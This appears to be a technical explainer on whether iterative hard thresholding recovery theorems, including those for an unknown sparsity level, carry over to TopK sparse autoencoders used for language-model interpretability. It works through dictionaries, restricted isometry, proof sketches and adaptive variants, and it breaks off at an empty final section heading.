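# Do iterative hard thresholding guarantees with unknown sparsity apply to TopK sparse autoencoders?

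## What do iterative hard thresholding and TopK sparse autoencoders compute?

Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) is a signal-processing algorithm that takes a vector and a fixed set of building-block vectors, and searches for a few blocks whose weighted sum reproduces the vector. A TopK sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to split that activity into parts people can understand. Both keep the k largest entries of a list and set the rest to zero. Mathematicians have proved that IHT finds the right blocks under certain conditions, and some of the proofs still hold when the user sets k too high. Users of autoencoders would like a similar proof, since nobody knows the right k for a language model. Whether the existing proofs apply to autoencoders depends on what else the two procedures have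 in common.

### Features and superposition

A layer of a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an activation vector x, a list of d numbers. Single entries of x tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one explains little. Researchers instead look for directions in the d-dimensional space that correspond to features, which are properties of the text such as being a question or mentioning dogs. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, and x is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) formalize this hypothesis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Most feature strengths are zero, because any given sentence has very few of the possible features.

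There are presumably far more such properties than d, which is a few thousand in many current models. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives a small example. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that only the first feature is on, and a negative h means that only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is on. If each feature is on with a small probability p, this happens with probability p², so rare features can share a dimension with few errors. Recovering them does require treating positive and negative values of h differently, because the best linear estimate from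 h captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

With more features, the same problem appears as interference. If we read a feature by taking the inner product of x with a probe vector, every other active feature whose direction overlaps the probe also contributes to the result. Garg and colleagues prove that one linear map can read all features to within a fixed error only if d grows almost as the square of the number active at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. A nonlinear method that solves for a sparse explanation of each input can work with d growing in proportion to that number, again ignoring logarithmic factors. IHT is a nonlinear method of this kind.

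### The sparse linear model

Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, with d rows and n columns, where n is larger than d. Signal processing calls D a dictionary and each column, scaled to length one, an atom. The list z of n strengths is the code, and the positions of its nonzero entries form its support. The model is then

x = Dz + e,

where z has only s nonzero entries and e collects whatever the atoms leave unexplained. The number s, the true sparsity, may differ from one input to the next.

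Even when D is known and e = 0, this equation does not determine z. For example, if d = 2 and the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector x = (0.6, 0.8) equals both a₃ and 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Any combination of these two solutions with weights that sum to one is also a solution. Solutions are never unique when n exceeds d, because some nonzero vectors v satisfy Dv = 0, and adding any multiple of v to a solution gives another solution. For an autoencoder with d = 2,048 and n = 32,768, the vectors that satisfy Dv = 0 form a space of at least 30,720 dimensions.

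Sparsity removes the ambiguity in the example, because a code with a single nonzero entry has to use a₃. For the general case, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) requires that, for some constant γ > 0, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2s nonzero entries. If two codes with s nonzero entries each give the same x, their difference v has at most 2s nonzero entries and Dv = 0, so v = 0 and the codes are identical. With noise, two such codes that each reproduce x to within ε can be as far as 2ε/γ apart, which is harmless when γ is near one but serious when γ is tiny.

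A unique sparse code can still be hard to find. With n = 32,768 and s = 50, there are roughly 10¹⁶¹ possible supports.

### Iterative hard thresholding

IHT avoids that search by repeatedly improving a guess. In *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, Blumensath and Davies (2008) analysed it for the problem of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. In that problem, D describes the measuring device, x holds the measurements and z is the signal.

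Hard thresholding, written H_k, keeps the k entries of a vector that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero, so H₂ turns (0.9, −1.4, 0.3) into (0.9, −1.4, 0). The algorithm starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← H_k(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)).

Dz is the reconstruction from the current code z, and the residual x − Dz is the part of x that it misses. Multiplying the residual by Dᵀ takes its inner product with every atom, so the result is large for atoms that point towards the residual. Adding this result to z is one step of gradient descent, with step size one, on half the squared reconstruction error, ½‖x − Dz‖². The sum usually has nonzero entries almost everywhere, and H_k cuts it back to k nonzero entries. Each iteration takes one multiplication by D, one by Dᵀ and a partial sort. A step of size one can overshoot if D lengthens vectors, so Blumensath and Davies first scale D down until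 it lengthens no sparse vector.

The three atoms above illustrate the iteration, even without that rescaling. Let x = a₃, so that s = 1, but suppose the user has guessed k = 2. The first round gives the code (0, 0.8, 1), which has the correct coefficient for a₃ but also wrongly includes a₂. Its reconstruction, (0.6, 1.6), is much too long. The second round returns (0, 0, 0.36), the third (0, 0.512, 1), and the fourth (0, 0, 0.59). Every two rounds, the remaining error is multiplied by 0.64, and the code converges to (0, 0, 1), which is correct although k was too large. This depends on the starting point. If the iteration had started from (0.6, 0.8, 0), it would never have moved, because that code already reproduces x exactly. The recovery theorems state conditions on D under which such incorrect fixed points do not prevent recovery.

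### Coherence and the restricted isometry property

The atom a₂ caused trouble because it points only 37 degrees away from a₃. Mutual coherence, written μ, measures the worst overlap of this kind in a dictionary. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j.

μ is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two are identical. When n exceeds d, μ cannot be zero. The Welch bound implies that it is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is about 0.015 for d = 4,096 and n = 65,536.

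The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns whole groups of atoms. For a given r, the constant δ_r is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_r)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_r)‖v‖²

holds for every v with at most r nonzero entries. In words, D changes the squared length of any r-sparse vector by at most a fraction δ_r. If δ_r is small, any r atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular, and D keeps different sparse codes well apart. One says that D has the RIP when δ_r is below one; the recovery theorems ask for something smaller.

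For two atoms, the measures agree. The atoms a₂ and a₃ have inner product 0.8. If both have coefficient 1/√2, the code has length one and the squared length of the result is 1.8. If one sign is flipped, the squared length is 0.2. No other length-one code on two atoms gives a squared length further from 1, so δ₂ = 0.8, which is also μ. The flipped case is the dangerous one because raising one coefficient while lowering the other barely changes x, and a little noise can hide the difference.

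With three atoms, a moderate μ does not rule out a large δ₃. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each pair has inner product −1/2, so μ is 0.5. The three vectors sum to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) give the same activation vector, δ₃ equals one, and no method can tell the two codes apart. Coherence does give a conservative upper bound, δ_r ≤ (r − 1)μ, which this example meets exactly. It can also be computed from a single matrix product, whereas checking δ_r directly means examining every group of r atoms.

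### The TopK autoencoder

For a language model, D is unknown too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI that appeared at ICLR 2025, took an older design called the k-sparse autoencoder and scaled it up to learn a dictionary from activation vectors alone. An encoder computes the code and a decoder turns it back into an approximation x̂ of the input:

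z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, b_pre is an offset, and TopK keeps the k largest outputs. The n columns of W_dec are the learned atoms, so W_dec plays the part of D. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset together to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖²,

averaged over a very large number of tokens. The loss contains no term for sparsity. Earlier autoencoders added a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which controlled the number of nonzero entries only indirectly and pushed all the coefficients towards zero. In the TopK design k fixes the number outright.

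Gao and colleagues rescale every atom to length one after each training step. They initialize the encoder's rows parallel to the corresponding atoms but do not constrain them to stay parallel. H_k ranks entries by absolute value, whereas TopK ranks them by signed value and so drops large negative outputs. Their code also sets any negative value among the k largest outputs to zero, which changes almost nothing in practice because these outputs are nearly always positive.

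An atom that never makes the top k contributes nothing to x̂, so it gets no gradient from the loss and training doesn't change it. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of atoms became permanently inactive in some of the team's experiments. To reduce this, they added an auxiliary loss. They count an atom as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, typically ten million. On each input, they take the dead atoms with the largest encoder outputs, usually 512, and train them to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the live atoms. They add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the total loss with a weight of about 1/32. With this term and the parallel start, 7% of atoms were dead in their largest autoencoder.

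Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million atoms on activations of GPT-4. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms or more, with k up to 512. The sizes in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) are more typical of what people now release. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with d between 2,048 and 5,120, n between about 32,000 and 128,000, and k equal to 50 or 100. Such an autoencoder uses between 0.06% and 0.3% of its atoms on each token. It uses the same number on every token, however much there is to describe, which Gao and colleagues call likely suboptimal.

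| | IHT | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | x, D and the chosen k | many examples of x, and the chosen n and k |
| Learned from data | nothing | encoder, atoms and offset |
| Steps for each input | many, each correcting the last | one pass through the encoder |
| What counts as success | a code close to the one that generated x | in training, low reconstruction error; in use, features that mean something |

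Starting from z = 0, the first iteration of IHT computes H_k(Dᵀx). The TopK encoder has nearly the same form, with W_enc in place of Dᵀ, but determining how closely they match requires a derivation. In the three-atom example, stopping after the first iteration would have left the incorrect atom a₂ in the code with coefficient 0.8. A trained encoder need not equal Dᵀ, so it may avoid this error.

### Four meanings of success

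Low reconstruction error is the easiest kind of success to measure. Researchers often report the fraction of variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.32 to 0.42 for Llama Scope, a released set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. The figure is 0.24 for a *Qwen-Scope* autoencoder with k = 50, excluding a small number of extremely long activation vectors. Lower error would not by itself show that the features are worth studying. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its atoms densely over the space, but its features would have no interesting structure.

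A code can reconstruct x exactly without having the right support, meaning the atoms that generated x. In the earlier example, the code (0.6, 0.8, 0) has no reconstruction error but an entirely wrong support. The IHT theorems address support recovery by taking D as given and bounding the distance between the computed code and the true one. When the dictionary is learned, there is no fixed numbering of atoms to compare, so Peng and colleagues instead ask whether the firing of some learned atom predicts, across many inputs, when a true feature is present.

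Peng and colleagues count a true direction as recovered if some learned atom has an inner product with it above a chosen threshold. This can be checked directly only on artificial data, because a language model's true directions are unknown. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes such a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built activation vectors from them and trained dictionaries of the same size. Two designs related to TopK did badly: BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active atoms only on average over a batch, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each atom. Both explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a learned atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same firing pattern. A dictionary can therefore explain much of the variance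 while missing nearly all the true directions. In a separate artificial test that the survey describes, the number of active atoms that best matched the true directions differed from the number that best matched the true firing patterns, so the setting that gives the most accurate atoms may not give the most accurate supports.

Most users of autoencoders want features that a person can interpret. A common automated test has a language model describe when an atom fires, then measures how well that description predicts when the atom fires on new text. A description can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high score. Korznikov and colleagues tried the test on autoencoders whose encoder or decoder they had frozen at random values, or whose atoms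 they had barely allowed to move. These scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training, so a high-scoring description is rather weak evidence that training has found a true direction.

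## What does hard thresholding guarantee when the true sparsity is unknown?

When the dictionary is known, the distance between the code that IHT computes and the code that generated x has a proved upper bound. Let x = Dz* + e, where z* is the true code, and let z⁽ᵗ⁾ be the code after t iterations from a start at zero. The main theorem of Blumensath and Davies holds for every z*, sparse or not, so it also covers a user who has guessed k wrongly. If δ_{3k} is below about 0.067, then

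‖z* − z⁽ᵗ⁾‖ ≤ 2⁻ᵗ ‖H_k(z*)‖ + 5ε_k,

ε_k = ‖z* − H_k(z*)‖ + ‖z* − H_k(z*)‖₁/√k + ‖e‖.

H_k(z*) contains the k largest true coefficients, the tail z* − H_k(z*) contains the rest, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. One term of the bound halves with every iteration, but the other, 5ε_k, does not shrink. If the length of H_k(z*) is 1,000 times ε_k, ten iterations bring the total error below 6ε_k.

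If k is below s, no code with k nonzero entries can equal z*, and even the best one has an error equal to the length of the vector of coefficients it leaves out. The theorem still applies, because ε_k includes these missed coefficients as well as the noise. How useful the bound is depends on how fast the coefficients fall off. Suppose s = 50, k = 40 and there is no noise. If forty coefficients equal 1 and the other ten equal 0.05, 5ε_k is about 1.2, while z* itself has length 6.3. If all fifty equal 1, 5ε_k is about 24, which is useless because a code of all zeros has an error of only 7.1. With fifty equal coefficients, the bound is smaller than the all-zero code's error only when k is at least 49.

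If k is at least s, the tail is zero, and the bound improves to 2⁻ᵗ‖z*‖ + 4‖e‖. An s-sparse code is also k-sparse for every larger k, so even the original theorem applies when k overestimates s. However, a larger k can make the condition on D harder to satisfy, because δ_{3k} never decreases as k grows.

### Why each iteration halves the error

The proof is short, and the later improvements all come from tightening one of its steps. Suppose that z* has at most k nonzero entries, and take D in the rescaled form that Blumensath and Davies use, in which it lengthens no 3k-sparse vector. Let β be the largest fraction by which D shortens the squared length of such a vector. They require β < 1/8, which is the same as δ_{3k} < 0.067 before rescaling. Write r = z* − z⁽ᵗ⁾ for the current error and a for the vector that IHT is about to threshold:

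a = z⁽ᵗ⁾ + Dᵀ(x − Dz⁽ᵗ⁾).

Substituting x = Dz* + e gives

z* − a = (I − DᵀD)r − Dᵀe.

If the atoms were all perpendicular, DᵀD would be the identity matrix I, and a single step would reach z* apart from the noise. The atoms can't all be perpendicular when there are more atoms than dimensions. But a small β makes DᵀD close to I on any small group of atoms, and the argument only uses small groups.

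Let B be the set of positions where z* or the next code, z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, is nonzero. On B, z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ is the closest vector to a that has only k nonzero entries, so it is at least as close to a as z* is. The route from z* to a and on to z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ is therefore at most twice as long as its first leg:

‖z* − z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾‖ ≤ 2‖(z* − a)_B‖.

Now split r into r_B, its part on B, and r_C, its part on the positions that only the current code occupies. On B, the difference z* − a equals

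(I − D_BᵀD_B)r_B − D_BᵀD_C r_C − D_Bᵀe,

where D_B and D_C hold the atoms at those positions. The eigenvalues of D_BᵀD_B lie between 1 − β and 1, so the term in r_B has length at most β‖r_B‖. The matrix D_BᵀD_C lists the overlaps between atoms in B and atoms in C. Up to sign, it is a block of I − DᵀD for the two groups combined, so it too multiplies lengths by at most β. The noise term is no longer than e. Together,

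‖z* − z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾‖ ≤ 4β‖r‖ + 2‖e‖.

When β is below 1/8, the factor 4β is below one half, so the noise from successive iterations adds up to at most 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)‖e‖ = 4‖e‖. The condition involves 3k atoms because the true code, the current code and the next code may each occupy k different positions.

The constant 5 comes from applying the same argument to a z* with more than k nonzero entries. Blumensath and Davies treat D times the tail as extra noise and show that this noise and e together have length at most ε_k. The combined noise contributes 4ε_k to the bound, and the tail itself, which IHT never recovers, contributes at most another ε_k.

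### The price of setting k too high

When z* has only s < k nonzero entries, the three codes occupy at most 2k + s positions instead of 3k. There is slack in the thresholding step as well. The factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality, and Shen and Li (2016), in *A Tight Bound of Hard Thresholding*, showed that the true worst case is milder. For any vector b, any s-sparse z* and any k ≥ s,

‖H_k(b) − z*‖ ≤ √ν ‖b − z*‖,

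ν = 1 + (ρ + √((4 + ρ)ρ))/2,

ρ = min{s, n − k}/(k − s + min{s, n − k}).

When k + s is at most n, ρ is s/k. The factor √ν is the golden ratio, about 1.618, when k = s, and it falls towards 1 as k grows. It falls because thresholding drops a true coefficient only if k other entries of b are at least as large. If k is much bigger than s, nearly all of those entries are zero in z*, so b was already far from z* and dropping the true coefficient adds little to the error.

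A small example shows that the bound is exact. Let s = 1 and k = 20, let b have 21 entries equal to 1, and let z* have a single nonzero coefficient of 5 in the last position. The distance from b to z* is √(20 + 16) = 6. All 21 entries of b are tied, so H_k can drop the last one, where z* is nonzero, and keep the 20 where z* is zero. The distance then becomes √(20 + 25) ≈ 6.71. The ratio of the two distances is 1.118, which is √ν for k = 20s.

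Putting √ν in place of 2 gives Shen and Li's theorem for IHT. If

δ_{2k+s} ≤ 1/√(8ν),

the error at least halves with every iteration, down to a constant multiple of ‖e‖. The 8 has a simple origin. Because r_B and r_C occupy different positions, ‖r_B‖ + ‖r_C‖ is at most √2‖r‖, so an iteration multiplies the error by at most √ν·√2·δ_{2k+s}, and the theorem sets this to one half. With the old factor of 2 the same calculation gives 0.18, the condition that Shen and Li quote from a 2009 paper by Blumensath and Davies. For k = s the new limit is 0.22, and for k = 20s it is 0.32.

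The limit of 0.32 is higher than 0.22, but it applies to groups of 41s atoms instead of 3s, and δ_r grows with r. We can compare the two conditions by how many rows a random D needs to satisfy each. Shen and Li cite the standard result that a random D satisfies δ_r ≤ δ with high probability once it has about C·δ⁻²·r·log(n/r) rows, for some constant C. With r = 2k + s and δ = 1/√(8ν), this number of rows is proportional to ν(2k + s), ignoring the logarithm.

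| k | Atoms in the condition | ν | Largest δ allowed | Rows needed, relative to k = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 3s | 2.62 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2s | 5s | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 5s | 11s | 1.56 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| 20s | 41s | 1.25 | 0.32 | 6.5 |
| 100s | 201s | 1.11 | 0.34 | 28 |

Overestimating the sparsity twofold requires less than a third more rows. A twentyfold overestimate requires 6.5 times as many, and would require nearly 14 times as many without the effect of ν. ν can reduce the requirement only so much further, because 1/√(8ν) never exceeds 0.354 while the number of atoms in the condition keeps growing. For a language model the number of rows, d, is fixed, so overestimating k instead lowers the s that a dictionary can handle. By this count, a random dictionary that is good enough for s = 65 when k is exactly right is good enough only for s = 10 when k is twenty times too large.

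Theorems of this kind also require 2k + s ≤ d, whatever the atoms are, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, which makes δ_r at least one when r exceeds d. With d = 2,048 and s = 50, k = 20s is already too large, since 2k + s = 2,050. For k within this limit, Shen and Li argue that finding the largest safe value for a given D is probably intractable, because it requires computing δ_{2k+s}.

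### Convergence without halving

IHT can still reach the right code if its error shrinks more slowly. For k = 2s, a theorem in *Iterative and greedy algorithms for the sparsity in levels model* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and King-Roskamp, 2019) requires δ_{6s} < 1/√3, or about 0.577. Each iteration then multiplies the error by at most √3·δ_{6s}, down to a floor set by the noise and by the coefficients beyond the s largest. This limit is much higher than Shen and Li's 0.25 for k = 2s, but it applies to 6s atoms instead of 5s, and convergence may be slow. At δ_{6s} = 0.5, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 48 iterations, compared with ten when the error halves at each iteration.

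Combining the steps above gives an even weaker condition. The error r and the set B both lie within the same 2k + s positions, so the terms in r_B and r_C together have length at most δ_{2k+s}‖r‖, without the extra √2. Each iteration then multiplies the error by at most √ν·δ_{2k+s}, so IHT converges whenever δ_{2k+s} is below 1/√ν. That limit is 0.618 for k = s, 0.707 for k = 2s and 0.894 for k = 20s. The ratios in the table stay the same because this limit is also proportional to 1/√ν.

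A condition on mutual coherence, μ, is easier to check. Donato and Levinson (2020) give a guarantee of this kind in *Structured Iterative Hard Thresholding with On- and Off-Grid Applications*. If the true code has at most k nonzero entries, each iteration multiplies the error, now measured as a sum of absolute values, by at most 3μk. The guarantee therefore requires μ < 1/(3k), and they remark that in practice this often holds only for very small k. For d = 4,096 and n = 65,536, the Welch bound keeps μ above 0.015, so the theorem cannot cover any k above 22, even with the best possible atoms.

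### Nearly parallel atoms

If two atoms have inner product 1 − ε, then δ₂ is at least 1 − ε, so for small ε the conditions above fail however sparse the codes are. Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, studied statistical data, where such pairs are common. They measured D by its restricted condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Dv‖²/‖v‖² over all nonzero v with at most r nonzero entries. For the atoms a₂ and a₃ of the earlier three-atom example, these values are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ is 9. They report that the best earlier result for any hard-thresholding method required κ to be at most 3.

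Jain and colleagues removed the fixed limit by letting k grow. Their theorem allows any finite κ, taken over groups of 2k + s atoms, provided that

k ≥ 32κ²s.

(The introduction to their paper gives 4 instead of 32.) The step size is 2/(3L), where L is the largest value of ‖Dv‖²/‖v‖². After a number of iterations proportional to κ·log(1/ε), the reconstruction loss, such as ½‖x − Dz‖², is within ε of the lowest loss that any s-sparse code achieves. The proof relies on the same effect that makes √ν small, which is that thresholding adds little error when it keeps many more entries than the target code has nonzero entries.

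This is a guarantee about reconstruction, but Jain and colleagues also derive one about the coefficients. For the loss ½‖x − Dz‖², the code z that the algorithm returns satisfies

‖z* − z‖ ≤ (2/α)·√(k + s)·max |⟨dᵢ, e⟩| + √(2ε/α),

where the maximum runs over all atoms dᵢ and α is the smallest value of ‖Dv‖²/‖v‖² over v with at most k + s nonzero entries. Without noise, running longer drives this to zero. With noise, the bound grows with √k, and since k must be of order κ²s, an ill-conditioned dictionary raises the bound both through k and through a small α.

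The theorem allows any finite κ, but κ can be finite only if 2k + s is at most d. With d = 2,048 and s = 50, the factor of 32 would require k to be 1,600 even for a perfect κ of 1, so the theorem cannot apply. With the factor of 4, κ could be at most about 2.2, which is stricter than the old limit of 3. Raising k to reach the theorem's minimum may also raise κ, because κ then covers larger groups of atoms, and a larger κ requires a still larger k. The theorem is most useful when d is large compared with s. For example, *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) uses it to prove that IHT can recover the weights of a small network in which most weights are zero. The unknown code in that proof is the list of weights, and the training data determine the dictionary, so the result does not directly apply to activations.

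Axiotis and Sviridenko (2022), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding with Adaptive Regularization*, show that plain IHT needs k of order κ²s, but that a small change to it reduces the requirement to order κs. For κ = 9, ignoring constants, this reduces the factor from 81 to 9. Their algorithm adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, with a separate weight for each atom. Ideally the weights would be zero on the true support and one elsewhere, but the true support is unknown. The algorithm therefore starts with every weight at one and lowers the weights where the current code has the most penalized mass. Axiotis and Sviridenko prove that whenever the algorithm stops making progress, at least a fraction of order 1/κ of that mass lies on the true support, so the weights there fall fast enough, relative to the rest, for the search to continue.

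The same two researchers had already reached order κs in *Sparse Convex Optimization via Adaptively Regularized Hard Thresholding* (2020), but with a slower, randomized algorithm that needed to know s and the best achievable loss. They list not needing s as an advantage of the newer algorithm. The user can indeed run it without the exact value of s, but still has to supply a k, and the theorem applies only if that k is at least of order κs.

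Probably no fast algorithm can go below order κs. *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves, assuming the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, that for every γ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always match the best s-sparse reconstruction, to within a chosen ε, using only about κ^(1−γ)·s atoms. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that no fast algorithm can distinguish a graph containing a small, nearly isolated set of vertices from one in which every set of that size has almost all its connections leading outside. The proof turns each graph into a sparse least-squares problem that has a good sparse solution only if the graph contains such a nearly isolated set.

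Results of this kind do not rule out a code that reconstructs x well with the wrong atoms. Lin and colleagues describe an older construction by Foster, Karloff and Thaler in which greedy methods that start outside the true support always rank a distractor above every true atom, so they never pick a true one. Allowing more atoms helps such methods reconstruct x but does not necessarily lead them to the features that generated it.

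### Methods that find k themselves

Some algorithms avoid a fixed k by increasing it as they run. Most build on Hard Thresholding Pursuit (HTP), which chooses k positions as IHT does and then finds the best coefficients on those positions by least squares. *Hard Thresholding Pursuit Algorithms*, by Bouchot, Foucart and Hitczenko, analyzes a graded version that keeps one entry in the first iteration, two in the second, and so on. If δ_{9s} < 1/3, the error is at most 2.45‖e‖ within 4s iterations. The condition covers 9s atoms because the code can have up to 4s entries by then, and consecutive codes may differ.

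The algorithm runs without knowing s, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Bouchot and colleagues give two, stopping after 4s iterations or stopping once the residual is at most 2.83‖e‖, and both keep the error below 9.38‖e‖. The first requires the user to know the sparsity and the second requires the noise level. They found no rule that requires neither. When x is an exact sparse combination, the user doesn't need to know either one, because the residual reaches zero and the algorithm can stop there. For a language model, both s and the size of e are unknown.

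Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hard Thresholding Pursuit*, get round this by assuming random noise, independent across the entries of x, with some unknown scale σ. Their Full-Adaptive HTP runs ordinary HTP once for every k up to a maximum and then picks the k that minimizes

log(squared reconstruction error) + K·(k/d)·log(n/k).

A larger k always allows a better fit, so the second term, in which K is a constant, penalizes larger k. If δ_{3s} < 0.3478 and d is large enough for the maximum k, the selected k is at most 2s with high probability. The coefficient error is then within a constant factor of the best that any method could guarantee, even if it knew s. The condition on D depends on the true s, so setting the maximum k high to be safe does not make that condition stricter, but it does require a larger d.

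In the same analysis, setting k too high loosens the error bound when noise is random. For HTP with a fixed k ≥ s and atoms scaled to length one, the final error bound is proportional to σ√(k·log(n/k)). Ignoring the logarithm, going from k = s to k = 20s multiplies the bound by about 4.5, because each extra atom gives the algorithm another way to fit noise. The larger k also requires the stricter condition on D.

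Finding the exact support also requires that no true coefficient be too small, because a weak feature may be lost in the noise. With atoms of length one, Zhang and colleagues require each nonzero coefficient to be at least a constant times σ√(log n). Their procedure then recovers the support exactly, with probability approaching one as the problem grows. They also cite a proof by Verzelen that no method can adapt to both an unknown s and an unknown σ when d is below a constant times s·log(n/s).

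*Robust Sparse Signal Recovery with Outliers* (Xu, Li and Zheng, 2026) considers a different kind of noise, in which a small fraction of the entries of x are arbitrarily wrong and the rest are exact. Its method minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, which limits the influence of the wrong entries, and adds one atom per outer iteration, as the graded method does. For "flat" codes, in which the largest and smallest nonzero coefficients differ by at most a fixed factor, the paper proves that with high probability the method reaches z* exactly at iteration s. The method can stop there without knowing s because the residual on the uncorrupted entries drops to zero, which would not happen if every entry were noisy.

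All of these methods choose k separately for each x, so they could adapt to sparsity that varies from token to token. But they need many iterations per input or, for Full-Adaptive HTP, a complete run for every candidate k.

### From small error to the right atoms

The theorems for IHT based on the restricted isometry property are uniform, meaning that one fixed, known D works for every sufficiently sparse code, including the hardest one. Blumensath and Davies point out that IHT does worse in numerical experiments than several methods with comparable or even weaker guarantees, because experiments measure performance on typical codes while the theorems bound it on the worst ones. IHT may also succeed where no theorem applies. In the three-atom example, k = 2 and s = 1, so the condition would concern five atoms in only two dimensions, yet the iteration from zero found the right code. Learned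 dictionaries may or may not meet the conditions, but failing them would not prove that recovery fails.

Blumensath and Davies also provide a check on the result. Under their condition on D, a code z with at most k nonzero entries and a residual ‖x − Dz‖ of at most η satisfies

‖z* − z‖ ≤ 1.07(η + 2ε_k).

They state this inequality for the iterates of IHT, as a stopping rule, but the proof uses only the sparsity of z and the condition on D. The inequality therefore holds for a sparse code from any source, including a single encoder pass. When D satisfies the condition, low reconstruction error implies nearly correct coefficients, so the misleading codes in the earlier examples cannot occur. However, D must be the dictionary that generated x, which an autoencoder's user does not have.

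Even when the coefficients are nearly correct, the support can be wrong. If k = 100 and s = 50, and all 100 entries of the computed code are nonzero, at least 50 of its atoms are false. Without noise, their coefficients shrink towards zero as the iterations continue, but with noise they may not. Suppose that ‖e‖ = 0.1 and the error bound is 4‖e‖ = 0.4. Every true atom with a coefficient above 0.4 must then appear in the computed support, but false atoms may also appear, with coefficients of up to 0.4. Deleting all entries of 0.4 or less would remove every false atom and keep every true one whose coefficient exceeds 0.8, but it might also remove true atoms with smaller coefficients. The user would also need to know the noise level to choose that cutoff.

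## Is a TopK encoder one step of iterative hard thresholding?

If each row of the encoder equals the matching atom, a TopK encoder computes exactly the first step of IHT, restricted to nonnegative codes. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this from the proximal gradient method, which minimizes an error subject to a penalty or a constraint. When there is a constraint, each iteration takes a gradient step on the error and then moves to the closest vector that satisfies the constraint.

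Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs x as Dz + b, where b is a fixed offset. Starting from a code z, a gradient step of size one on ½‖x − b − Dz‖² gives

u = z + Dᵀ(x − b − Dz).

If the constraint is that a code have at most k nonzero entries, the closest such code to u is H_k(u), and the method is IHT applied to x − b. Zhu and colleagues also require every entry to be nonnegative. Wherever the code may be nonzero, the best value is then uᵢ if uᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. Compared with leaving that position at zero, this reduces the squared distance to u by uᵢ² if uᵢ is positive and by nothing if it is negative. The best k positions are therefore those with the largest positive entries. TopK keeps exactly these once it sets negative values to zero. Starting from z = 0, the first step is

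z = TopK(Dᵀ(x − b)).

The encoder of Gao and colleagues is the same expression with W_enc in place of Dᵀ. The rows of W_enc start out parallel to the atoms, so at the start of training the encoder computes one step of IHT, apart from the scale of the coefficients. Training then moves the rows away from the atoms.

Replacing the limit k with a fixed penalty λ on each nonzero coefficient turns the encoder into a JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for every atom. The step then keeps an entry uᵢ only when ½uᵢ² exceeds λ, so the threshold is √(2λ).

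Unlike IHT, a trained TopK encoder stops after one step, uses learned rows and allows no negative coefficients. The sign restriction barely affects the theorems if the true code z* has no negative entries. The proof by Blumensath and Davies uses only the fact that thresholding returns a vector at least as close to its input as z* is. Nonnegative TopK does this too, because it returns the nonnegative k-sparse vector closest to its input, and z* is itself nonnegative and k-sparse. The tight bound of Shen and Li also holds, because setting negative entries to zero never moves a vector farther from a nonnegative z*.

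A nonnegative autoencoder needs two atoms, d and −d, for a feature that can take either sign. Zhu and colleagues give gender as an example. The two atoms have inner product −1, so μ and δ₂ are both 1, and no theorem based on either can cover the whole dictionary. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value, which is the hard thresholding step of IHT. In one of their tests, a single atom responds positively to "man" and negatively to "woman". They report that AbsTopK reconstructs better than TopK or JumpReLU across four language models.

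### After a single step

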